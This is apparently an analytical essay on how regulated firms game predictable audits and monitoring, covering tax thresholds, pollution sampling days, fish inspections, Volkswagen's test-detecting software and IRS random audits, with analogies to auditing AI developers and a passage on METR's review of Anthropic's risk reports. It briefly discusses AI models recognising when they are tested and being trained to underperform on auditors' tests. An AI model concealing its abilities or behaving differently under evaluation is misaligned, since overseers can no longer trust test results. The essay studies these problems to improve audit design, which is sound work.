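There are 130 extra firms just below the €6 million line and 130 missing between it and €6.4 million, so some firms seem willing to report almost €400,000 less to escape the unit. In *Firms' Responses to Tax Enforcement Strategies*, an early draft covering nearly all Spanish firms from 1999 to 2007, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2013) calculated that firms cut their reported revenue by up to 7.5%. A firm making the largest cut would otherwise have reported about €6.5 million.

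Bunching was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez take this as a sign that monitoring and records reinforce each other. A firm has less reason to avoid extra auditors if its sales leave no records for them to check.

An auditor cannot tell from a bump in the counts which firms caused it. In the example, 400 of the 530 firms just below the line would have been there anyway, so an auditor who accused one of the 530 at random would be wrong about three times in four. The bump also looks the same whether firms hid sales or turned customers away.

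California's AI law has similar thresholds, at 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in revenue. A developer could stay below one by stopping a training run slightly early or delaying some sales until January. With so few developers, no bump would be visible below the thresholds, so a regulator would have to look at each company near them individually.

### Moving the misstatement

When auditors start to check one line of a report, a firm can correct that line and change another to compensate. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 emails asking firms to correct old returns that showed less revenue than third parties, such as customers and credit card companies, had reported for them. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, compared each firm's returns before and after the email. Those business years were over, so the firms could change only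 what they reported. Firms that received no email almost never amended their returns.

Only 11–19% of the notified firms filed an amended return, depending on the round of emails. Some emails never arrived. The authority also had little power over firms that ignored them, since it could not prosecute a firm for failing to amend until it had delivered a written notice in person.

When the email stated the size of the discrepancy, firms that reported more revenue added 93 cents for every dollar of it. But they also reported 96 cents of extra costs for every dollar of added revenue, so each dollar of discrepancy raised their taxable profit by less than four cents.

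The authority's sample email describes a firm that declared $190,500 when third parties had reported $255,300. A firm that responded in the average way would add about $60,000 in revenue and $58,000 in costs, leaving only about $2,400 in extra profit. Firms most often changed the line "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify without a full audit.

Honest mistakes probably don't explain the discrepancies. Before the emails, 28% of the notified firms had reported no revenue, and more than half of the discrepancies exceeded $50,000.

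Some of the added costs may have been real, though, because firms had a reason to hide costs as well as revenue. Tax officials told Carrillo and colleagues that a firm's reported profit rate was a key factor in choosing audits, and many owners and accountants said they watched it closely. Suppose a firm has $1 million in revenue and $900,000 in costs, but wants to report a profit of only $20,000. If it reports all its revenue, its profit rate will be a suspicious 2%. If it reports $200,000 in revenue and $180,000 in costs, the rate will match its true rate of 10%. If an email then leads the firm to report more revenue, it can also report real costs it had left off.

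An AI developer could respond to an audit in the same way. Suppose an auditor regrades a hacking test and the developer has to correct its model's reported score from 12 to 23, above the danger threshold. The developer could then add a claim that its safeguards block nearly all misuse, which is much harder to check than a score. An auditor who corrects one claim should look at whatever the developer changes next.

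### Behaving on inspection days

Many American monitoring sites for particle pollution have sampled the air on only one day in six, because a technician must collect each filter and a laboratory must analyse it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the sampling dates a year in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure the air on the other five days.

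Near 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. Counties that break the limit face stricter rules for factories and can lose federal highway money.

Zou tested whether something other than the schedule could explain the pattern:

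- Sites that sampled every day had no gap.
- More than 800 sites that measured pollutants without a legal limit also had no gap, although most of them followed the same calendar.
- When 490 of the one-in-six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared.

After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it had monitored and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days, so pollution on unmonitored days better reflects its usual level.

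Local governments seem to have helped. When they expect bad air, they issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Factories that could easily change their output may also have contributed. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which typically run at about 60% of capacity, whereas coal power plants often have to run around the clock.

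A newer analysis is less convincing. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that from 2014 to 2020, pollution around sites that sampled one day in three was about 9% higher on unmonitored days. Zou had found almost no gap at such sites, and the newer results for sites that sampled one day in six were inconclusive. The inspector general's office compared simple averages without accounting for wildfires or other influences. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses.

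The inspector general also found about 4% more pollution when daily sites were offline. A known sampling schedule can't explain that gap, because these sites are supposed to sample every day. But local agencies generally need to report only 75% of scheduled samples, so they could plan maintenance for days when they expect bad air. The inspector general found no proof that any agency had done so. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a way to detect the practice, using public air quality warnings to infer which days an agency expected to be bad. An AI developer has a similar opportunity to avoid reporting bad results if it can leave failed or unfinished tests out of its system card.

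### Fish vendors and surprise visits

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment in which the national fisheries agency agreed to vary its inspections at random in September 2015. The experiment covered 106 groups of market vendors, each of which rotated between neighbourhoods on fixed days of the week. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one, and did not visit the other 23. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

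The researchers sent people posing as customers to ask for hake. Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling it by 19 percentage points compared with uninspected markets. Predictable inspections reduced it by six points, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant and supports the theoretical case for random timing when a regulator wants to change behaviour.

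Vendors also learned what the inspectors overlooked. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, because inspectors tended to be lenient about frozen hake. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected markets used one of these tricks. Inspections reduced sales of openly displayed hake by 18 points. With hidden and frozen fish included, the drop was 13 points and no longer statistically significant, so an agency that counted only the fish on display would have overestimated its success.

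Visiting more often did not clearly help. Hake sales fell by 7 points among vendors inspected twice a week and 16 points among those inspected once a week, a difference that may be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that extra visits taught vendors the inspectors' habits sooner. Zou's results suggest that more frequent checks do help, since the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was much smaller at sites that sampled more often. The two studies may differ because smoke is harder to hide from an air monitor than fish is from an inspector.

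The same vendors sold more hake at markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not been visiting. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the agency itself chose which of a group's markets to inspect.

### Passing the test itself

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a set pattern of speeds. The software checked for signs of this test, such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. It ran the pollution controls fully only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

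Researchers at West Virginia University attached portable instruments to cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They found that two Volkswagen models met the emissions limit in the laboratory but far exceeded it on the road. Regulators then ran more tests and pressed the company for an explanation until it confessed.

Surprise laboratory tests of randomly chosen cars would not have caught Volkswagen, because the software responded to the test itself. Even with an audit rate of 100%, the detection power would have been almost zero. The road tests worked because they changed the conditions that the software used to recognise a test. Some AI models can also recognise when someone is testing them.

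### Secrecy, surprise and a random share

Keeping the selection rule secret is the simplest remedy. Spanish firms could stay below €6 million because they knew the figure, while Norwegians with large deductions did not know what amount would put them into the tax office's scoring system. But firms can guess the obvious parts of a secret formula, such as an unusually low profit rate, and learn others from experience, as the Chilean vendors did in less than a month.

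Keeping a schedule secret also helps little if it follows a fixed pattern. The EPA stopped publishing its sampling calendar in December 2024 after its Office of Inspector General raised concerns. If the one-in-six-day cycle continues, anyone who learns a single sampling date can calculate the rest. State and local agencies still receive the calendar because they run the monitors, and Zou's evidence suggests that local officials were among those gaming it.

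Unannounced random timing deals with both problems, but it costs more. The Chilean agency had to keep inspectors on call for longer, and an air monitor with a manual filter needs a technician on whichever day is drawn. Zou therefore also recommends replacing manual filters with continuous monitors. The share of fine-particle monitoring sites that sampled intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% by 2023.

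Random audits of subjects that no trigger has flagged reduce the benefit of avoiding the trigger. Suppose an audit costs a firm an average of €100,000 in extra tax and staff time, and the chance of one is 30% above a revenue line and 2% below it. Staying below the line is then worth €28,000 a year. If the tax office also audits 10% of firms below the line at random, raising their total chance to about 12%, the benefit falls to about €18,000. The office could instead remove the line by letting the audit rate rise gradually, from 2% at €4 million to 30% at €8 million. Reporting €100,000 less revenue would then save a firm only about €700.

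Independent measurements can help even when inspections are predictable. Factories that know the sampling dates cannot hide their pollution on other days from a satellite. The EPA agreed to build a screening tool that uses satellite data to flag suspicious sites. Secure logs of an AI developer's tests could serve a similar purpose.

### The case for publishing the rules

Secrecy harms honest firms because a company that doesn't know why auditors keep choosing it cannot tell whether they have singled it out unfairly, and a court cannot easily review a secret formula. Pakistan's confidential criteria led to a lawsuit for this reason. Secrecy can also protect a regulator that spares its friends or picks on its critics.

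Honest firms can also learn from published criteria where to take care. If an auditor announces that it will examine any test in which the model had fewer than ten attempts, a careful developer can run more attempts or prepare an explanation. A dishonest developer may instead invent attempts to reach ten, but that lie is riskier if the auditor can ask for the logs.

Ecuador's emails offer some evidence that disclosure can improve reporting. In the round that did not state the third-party figure, firms that raised their reported revenue added 36 cents per dollar of discrepancy, compared with 93 cents in later rounds that stated it. Firms apparently underestimated how much the authority knew. But more than a third of the amending firms in the later rounds reported exactly the stated figure, which was probably lower than their true revenue. The rounds covered different firms and years, so the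 wording may not explain the whole difference.

Publishing a trigger does more harm when firms can easily avoid it. A developer can easily change a test score in its own report, but its age is almost impossible to change, and its revenue is somewhere in between, as the Spanish firms showed. An auditor can publish the overall audit rate and the triggers that are hard to avoid, while keeping secret the dates and the specific items it will sample.

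### Gaming that leaves no statistical trace

These studies detect gaming only where it leaves a pattern that researchers know to look for. A Spanish business with €8 million in revenue could escape the large-taxpayer unit by splitting into two companies with €4 million each. The split would not add to the bump in the number of firms just below €6 million, so the absence of a bump does not prove that no business is avoiding the threshold.

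The independent measurements also have gaps. The satellite in Zou's study passed over at about 10:30 in the morning, so a factory that polluted at night could have escaped both the satellite and, on five days out of six, the monitor on the ground. The shoppers in Chile could not safely look for bribes or threats, and they did not measure how much hake each stall sold. In Ecuador, third-party records missed most cash sales to consumers, so a firm whose reported revenue matched the authority's figure could still have been hiding a lot of revenue.

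Statistical methods are also much worse at detecting rare or one-off deception. Zou could detect a gap of 1.6% because the schedule repeated about 60 times a year at more than a thousand sites. If a developer removes one damaging result from one system card, the data will show no cycle or bump for these methods to detect.

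## Random audit samples as a measure of true noncompliance

A random audit sample can measure how common violations are, but it counts only the violations that auditors recognise. In random audits of American tax returns for 2006 to 2013, auditors found that people had failed to report 4.0% of their income. The auditors found almost no unreported income among the very richest, but other evidence showed that they had missed much of what those people were hiding.

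### What targeted audits reveal about a rate

Targeted audits put only wide limits on the noncompliance rate. Suppose an auditor picks the 100 most suspicious of 1,000 safety claims and finds that 30 are false. The other 900 could all be true or all be false, so the noncompliance rate could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. A rate near 3% seems more likely, but only if the auditor is good at picking out false claims, and nobody has tested that on the claims that looked fine.

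If the auditor had drawn the 100 claims at random, the examined claims would differ from the unexamined ones only by chance. If 30 of the 100 were false, the true rate would probably lie between about 21% and 39%.

### Weighting a stratified sample

A stratified sample lets an auditor examine suspicious groups more heavily and still measure the whole population, because each item's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. Let *N* be the number of items in the population and *πᵢ* the probability of selecting item *i*. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if the auditor finds a violation in that item and 0 if not. The estimated rate, summed over the audited items, is

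*(1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ).*

In this hypothetical example, an auditor samples 1,000 safety claims, 200 of which a trigger has flagged.

| Group | Claims | Audited | Weight | Found false | Estimated total false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 50 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Unflagged | 800 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 40 |

The estimate is 80 false claims out of 1,000, or 8%. Without the weights, it would be 12 out of 90, or 13%, because the auditor sampled flagged claims at five times the rate of the others.

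The weights also affect the margin of error. If group *h* has *N_h* items, of which the auditor examines *n_h* and finds a share *p_h* to be false, the variance of the estimate is approximately the sum over the groups of

*(N_h/N)² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × p_h(1 − p_h) / (n_h − 1).*

The standard error is the square root of this sum, or 2.9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the unflagged group, where one more false claim would raise the estimate by two percentage points.

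With the same 90 audits, a stratified sample would give the most precise estimate if the auditor examined 28 flagged claims and 62 unflagged ones. The standard error would fall to about 2.6 points, but the auditor would expect to find about nine false claims instead of 12.

The same method can estimate the share of income that goes unreported. The tax office replaces *yᵢ* with the income each person failed to report, then divides the weighted total by an estimate of everyone's true income. The result can differ greatly from the share of people who made a mistake, since a few people may account for most of the unreported income.

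### The IRS's random audits and the tax gap

For decades, the IRS has used random audits to measure compliance. Under its Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, auditors went through each selected return line by line. Its successor, the National Research Program, is meant to be about as comprehensive at a lower cost and with less burden on taxpayers. Auditors compare the whole return with reports from employers and banks, the taxpayer's own records, and what is typical of other taxpayers.

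*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) uses 105,167 of these audits, from tax years 2006 to 2013. The sample includes 12,003 people in the top 1% by reported income. Their share of the sample is about 11 times their share of the population, and sampling weights correct for this.

The IRS uses the audits in its official estimate of the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. In October 2024 the agency projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022, or 15% of all tax owed (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*). It expected to collect about $90 billion of this eventually, leaving a net gap of $606 billion.

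Underreporting on filed returns accounted for $539 billion of the total. Another $94 billion was tax that people reported but did not pay on time, and $63 billion was owed by people who did not file on time or at all. A random sample of filed returns cannot include people who never filed, so the IRS needs other data to count them. Similarly, a random sample of the claims in a system card cannot include a test that the developer left out.

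The audits of individuals behind the 2022 figure covered returns for 2014 to 2016. *The Federal Tax Gap* (McDermott, 2023) reports an average gap of $496 billion for those years, also 15% of tax owed. For later years, the IRS assumes that compliance stays at the level it estimated from the older audits, so the increase of $200 billion mostly reflects growth in tax owed. This method would mostly have missed any increase in cheating after 2016.

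EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reports that the next update was due in autumn 2025 and had not appeared by 17 November 2026. Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, has questioned how useful the estimates are and told Congress he was involved in a review of how much of the gap is "addressable". Johnson, who started a research programme at the IRS, accepts that a review may be worthwhile but wants the updates to continue in the meantime. Without them, it will be hard to tell how recent staffing and tax law changes have affected compliance.

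The IRS redesigned the audit programme for tax year 2019 and has been working on AI models for it. *Tax Gap*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, says the agency could better document its work on the models.

Random audits show whether a return is wrong but not whether the taxpayer meant to cheat. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) used simulations to estimate that deliberate fraud costs the government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, or about 2% to 6% of tax owed. The width of this range suggests that little is known about intent.

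### From violations found to violations present

A random sample measures the rate at which auditors find violations. If auditors never raise false alarms, the noncompliance rate is

*rate found / detection power.*

If auditors find violations in 3% of randomly drawn reports and their detection power is 0.3, the true rate is 0.03/0.3, or 10%. This estimate depends heavily on the detection power, since the same 3% implies a true rate of 6% if the power is 0.5 and 15% if it is 0.2. Dividing by 0.3 also more than triples the margin of error from sampling.

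False alarms push the estimate in the other direction. If auditors wrongly report a violation in a share *f* of the reports that are in order, the corrected formula is

*(rate found − f) / (detection power − f).*

When auditors find violations in 3% of reports and *f* is 1%, the true rate is 6.9% instead of 10%. When *f* is 3%, the finding is consistent with no violations. An auditor of safety claims should therefore confirm each apparent violation before estimating a rate, particularly if violations are rare.

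A sample with no violations also says less when detection is weak. Suppose an auditor draws 60 reports at random from a large population and finds nothing wrong. If the true rate is *v* and the detection power is *d*, the chance of this result is

*(1 − vd)⁶⁰.*

The upper 95% bound is the value of *v* at which this chance falls to 5%. With perfect detection the bound is 4.9%, so the auditor can be fairly confident that no more than about one report in 20 is false. With a detection power of 0.3, the bound rises to 16%. The auditor would need about 200 clean audits, instead of 60, to lower it to 5%.

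If the detection power is below 4.9%, the bound reaches 100%, because even if every report were false, 60 audits would have more than a 5% chance of finding nothing. A regulator told that an auditor checked 60 safety claims and found no problems should ask how often the auditor's method detects a problem when there is one.

### Estimating detection power by comparing auditors

The IRS estimates its auditors' detection power by comparing how much different auditors find. Suppose two auditors each receive 100 returns at random. One finds $300,000 of unreported income and the other finds $100,000. Since the two sets should contain similar amounts of unreported income, the second auditor probably missed at least $200,000. If the first auditor found everything, the second has a detection power of one third.

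Detection controlled estimation, which developed from Feinstein's 1991 model of evasion and detection, extends this comparison to many auditors and many kinds of return. The IRS uses it to estimate how much unreported income auditors would have found if they had all been as good as the best.

Guyton and colleagues calculate that auditors found unreported income equal to 3.8% of true income for 2008 to 2013, and that the official method's correction for undetected income adds another 6.9%, for a total of 10.7%. Auditors therefore found about 36% of the estimated total.

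The method relies on two strong assumptions:

- The IRS assigns returns to auditors more or less at random. If it gives the most suspicious returns to its best auditors, they will find more partly because there is more to find, and the correction will be too large.
- The best auditors find everything. If they find only 80%, true unreported income is 25% higher than the estimate.

Auditors who find the most unreported income may also be wrong more often. The estimates use auditors' initial recommendations, made before taxpayers can challenge them. In targeted audits of the top 0.01%, taxpayers dispute more than half of the extra tax that auditors recommend. Some disputes concern arrangements whose legality is unclear, so the true amount of unreported income is partly a legal question.

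Changing the method can also change the estimates substantially. Unreported income was estimated at about 14% of true income under an older version and 11% under the newer one. Between the same two versions, estimated underreporting of capital gains rose from 13% to 23%, largely because the IRS had reclassified them as income that is harder to check.

### What random audits missed at the top

Before any correction, the random audits found that people in most of the income distribution had failed to report 4% to 5% of their true income, compared with only 0.6% in the top 0.01%. The richest Americans may have reported their income more fully, or the audits may have missed more of what they hid.

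Targeted audits helped to show that random audits missed evasion among the top 0.01%. In an average year the IRS audited 17% of this group and recommended $967 million in additional tax. Even if everyone it did not audit had paid in full, the group would have evaded 1.2% of the tax it owed. The random audits produced an estimate below 0.05%. Chance might explain why that estimate fell below the 1.2% minimum, but the minimum assumes that the unaudited 83% evaded nothing. Guyton and colleagues show that the random audits are precise enough to rule out twice the minimum, which is the rate they should have found if the targeted audits had caught half of the evasion.

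Some of the missing income was in foreign bank accounts. In 2008 the US government began a crackdown on offshore tax evasion, and tens of thousands of people came forward. Guyton and colleagues found 187 people who had been randomly audited and later reported a foreign account for the first time between 2009 and 2011. Auditors had noticed a problem with foreign accounts in fewer than five of those cases.

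Auditors did not specifically check whether people had reported foreign accounts before tax year 2009, but they did little better once they started. Of the 41 people they audited who had American addresses and later disclosed a tax haven account for the first time, they again caught fewer than five.

These samples are small, and they leave out some of the auditors' successes, because a person whose account an auditor had already found would have had nothing left to disclose. Guyton and colleagues therefore made a second comparison and found that nearly 7% of everyone in the top 0.01% appeared on their lists of people who had disclosed offshore accounts, far more than the random audits would suggest. The lists cover only people who came forward, so the true share was probably higher.

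Private businesses were a bigger gap in the audits. Many wealthy Americans own partnerships or S corporations, which pay no corporate income tax and pass their profits to their owners' tax returns. An auditor examining an owner's return could check whether the owner had copied the company's figure correctly, but seldom examined whether the company had calculated it honestly. These businesses provided up to 45% of the income of the highest earners and less than 5% of the income of the bottom 90%.

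The audits of individuals found that owners had failed to report 4.6% of their income from such private businesses. Sole proprietors, whose business accounts the auditors examined directly, had left out 37%. A separate programme of random audits examined 4,515 S corporations for 2003 and 2004 and found 19.5% of their true net income unreported, more than four times the 4.6% found in the audits of individuals.

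Even the audits of companies may have missed the most elaborate evasion. They found only about 5% of income unreported at large S corporations whose owners were in the top 0.1%. But owners with very high incomes and large S corporations were especially likely to join schemes in which a business pays "insurance" premiums to an offshore company that its owner also controls. An internal IRS review found that most of the schemes owners disclosed were abusive.

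The same audit procedures would have missed the same accounts in any sample, so random selection did not cause the omission. A larger sample would only have given a more precise estimate of what ordinary auditors could find.

### When it pays to hide from the auditor

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern by adding one choice to Allingham and Sandmo's model of tax evasion. A taxpayer can lower the chance of detection by paying a fixed cost, for example to set up a foreign company.

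Suppose concealment costs $50,000 and reduces the chance of getting caught from 20% to 2%. Two people each hide 10% of their income and would lose half of the hidden amount, in tax and fines, if an auditor found it. For a person who earns $200,000, concealment reduces the expected loss by 18% of $10,000, or $1,800, which is far less than it costs. For a person who earns $20 million, it reduces the expected loss by 18% of $1 million, or $180,000, which is $130,000 more than it costs.

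In the model, everyone above a certain income chooses concealment, provided that the share of income they want to hide does not shrink towards zero as they get richer. Random audits can then get both the level of evasion and the ranking of groups wrong. Suppose ordinary taxpayers fail to report 8% of their income and auditors find half of it, while the richest fail to report 12% and auditors find a twentieth of it. The measured rates are 4% for ordinary taxpayers and 0.6% for the richest, so the richest look much more honest even though they evade more.

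Raising the audit rate can make this worse. If the extra audits detect only unconcealed evasion, people have more reason to conceal it, and some who used to hide income crudely will start to hide it well. The measured noncompliance rate could then fall because evaders are hiding income better, and the tax office might mistake this for success.

A large AI developer might face a similar choice. Training a model to do badly on an auditor's standard tests could cost about the same for a developer of any size, while the gain from an earlier release grows with the size of the business. If so, the largest developers would have the strongest reason to conceal what their models can do, and routine audits would reveal the least about them.

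### How much the richest 1% really hide

No audit sample properly covers offshore accounts and private businesses, so Guyton and colleagues had to estimate the missing income from assumptions. They present three scenarios, shown here before adding detection-controlled estimation.

| Estimate | Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | Share of the top 1%'s true income that is unreported |
|---|---|---|
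| Found by random audits | 11.4% | 2.3% |
| Low scenario | 20.7% | 5.6% |
| Benchmark | 33.0% | 9.2% |
| High scenario | 44.2% | 14.9% |

For offshore income, the benchmark assumes that Americans held $1,058 billion in tax havens in 2007, hid 95% of it and earned a taxable return of 6%. This gives about $60 billion of hidden income. The high scenario assumes $1.5 trillion, all of it hidden and earning 11%, which gives $165 billion. Banks began reporting on foreign accounts after this period, and their reports fit the benchmark reasonably well.

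For private businesses, the benchmark assumes that owners at every income level fail to report 20% of business profits. The low scenario uses nearly the same overall rate but follows the pattern found in the S corporation audits, with less of the missing income at the very top. This difference in distribution explains most of the gap between the two scenarios for private businesses. The audits were probably worst at detecting unreported income at the top, so the low scenario may well be too low, but there is no good evidence on by how much.

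The published estimates have become more cautious. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gave a preferred estimate in which offshore and business evasion raised the top 1%'s unreported income by half. The 2025 version emphasises the range of estimates instead. All three of its scenarios put the top 1%'s share well above what the auditors found, and that conclusion is much more reliable than any one figure.

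### The dispute with Auten and Splinter

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter argued in 2021 that the paper's first version exaggerated evasion at the top. They did not dispute that random audits miss offshore and business income, according to *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (2021), a reply by Reck, Risch and Zucman, three of the paper's authors. Much of Auten and Splinter's criticism concerned detection controlled estimation, which the IRS designed to estimate a national total, not to show who evades.

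The first version multiplied the unreported income that auditors found on each return by a fixed number, usually about 3.4. This can give the right total but the wrong amount for each person, as a simplified version of an example in the reply shows. Ten people each hide $100,000. One gets a thorough auditor who finds all of it, and the other nine get typical auditors who find 20%. Together the auditors find $280,000, so multiplying every result by 3.57 gives the correct total of $1 million. But the person with the thorough auditor appears to have hidden $357,000, and each of the others about $71,000.

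Auten and Splinter pointed out that people with large detected amounts have often already had a thorough auditor, so their amounts need a smaller multiplier. Applying the same multiplier to everyone can place these people too high in the income distribution and make evasion look more concentrated than it is.

Reck and colleagues replied that there is also an opposite error, in which a rich person who hides a great deal but gets a typical auditor is corrected too little and may be ranked too low. This happens more often if thorough auditors are rare. The net effect depends on how auditors' skill and taxpayers' evasion are distributed, which nobody knows.

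They also tried Auten and Splinter's alternative, in which the multiplier falls from 8 for the smallest detected amounts to 1 for the largest. It lowered estimated evasion in the top 1% and raised it in the bottom 95%. Reck and colleagues conceded that a uniform multiplier might overstate evasion at the very top, but objected that the alternative multipliers had no empirical basis.

In the 2025 version, Guyton and colleagues divide the national correction among income groups rather than multiplying individual results as before. They do this under three assumptions, and the choice of assumption changes the estimated rate of underreporting in the top 0.1% by about 10 percentage points. With everything included, the top 1%'s share of unreported income ranges from 21.9% to 39.4%. The lower end is now fairly close to the estimate of about 18% in Auten and Splinter's later work.

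The dispute matters more for enforcement than for estimates of inequality. The top 1% received 20.3% of reported income, and the various corrections put their share between 20.3% and 22.4%. But an office that believed the uncorrected audits would see little reason to examine the richest taxpayers more closely.

### Finding out what auditors miss

Evidence from outside the audit programme, such as the offshore disclosures, can reveal violations that all auditors overlook and that comparing auditors with each other would therefore miss. If auditors caught at most four of the 187 people who later disclosed accounts, their detection power for this kind of evasion was around 2% or less. That figure is somewhat too low because the 187 leave out some evaders whom auditors did catch.

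Dividing the observed violation rate by a detection power as low as 2% would not give a useful estimate of the true rate. Each violation found would count as 50, so one lucky discovery would greatly change the estimate. It makes more sense to improve the detection method first and then draw a new sample.

An AI auditor could look from the start for outside evidence that a claim it accepted was false. Incidents and employees' disclosures will sometimes provide this evidence. Such cases can expose a whole category of violation that the audit method misses, although they are not a random sample of the auditor's mistakes.

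The auditor could also store the models and logs behind a random sample of accepted claims and test them again when better methods exist. Suppose the auditor examined 200 random claims and found three false ones, and a stronger test two years later finds six more among the 197 accepted claims. The first test's detection power was at most 3/9, or 33%, and the estimated noncompliance rate should have been at least 4.5% instead of 1.5%.

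A quicker option is to plant known faults. A separate team could give the auditor ten models trained to hide a dangerous ability, mixed with ordinary ones, and count how many the auditor identifies. Finding three would suggest a detection power of about 30%, although with only ten models the true figure could be from about 7% to 65%. The result would also apply only to faults like the planted ones, and a developer may have thought of a better way to hide an ability.

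## Case reports: what outside checks of AI developers have found

Outside evaluators have found faults in what AI developers report, including a miscounted survey and an estimate that made AI's effect on research sound smaller than it probably was. They did most of this work with the developer's permission, and the developer usually had some control over what they could publish. Judging by the terms of the main cases, nobody has published a check whose subject was chosen at random. The cases therefore show some ways safety claims go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

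### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause.

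METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, studied the acceleration of AI research and development from inside Anthropic and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

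Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimates of how much faster scores on it have risen since October 2025:

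| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to these tests than other companies' models. METR also guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and says this is very uncertain.

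Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

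Readers can therefore examine only part of the evidence on the two conditions in Anthropic's policy. Some of the evidence on speed is public, but it gives a range from well below the threshold to well above it. METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the cause are redacted. Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is plausible, since publishing research methods could accelerate the whole industry, but it does not justify withholding the evidence from a regulator bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

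### A figure just below two

METR's access also let it compare a public safety claim with the private version. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

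METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

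The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not plainly false, but it left out that the estimate was 1.97 against a threshold of two. An auditor would normally treat a result that close as a reason to check further, like the score of 19 in the earlier hacking example. Only the private report showed how close it was, so an auditor who used the published documents to decide what to check would have missed it.

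Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in this assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended investor filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

The faults METR found in an earlier Anthropic Risk Report, from February 2026, were more ordinary. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used Claude Opus 4.6 to argue that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

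METR said that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and there was no public sign that the model had automated a key field of research. The miscount looked like an honest mistake and the survey was a weak test, so an auditor could have found two of the four faults described at the start, even though the report's conclusion was probably right. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version, which fits the Norwegian and Danish evidence that audits are effective at correcting careless errors.

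### Six days with OpenAI's agents

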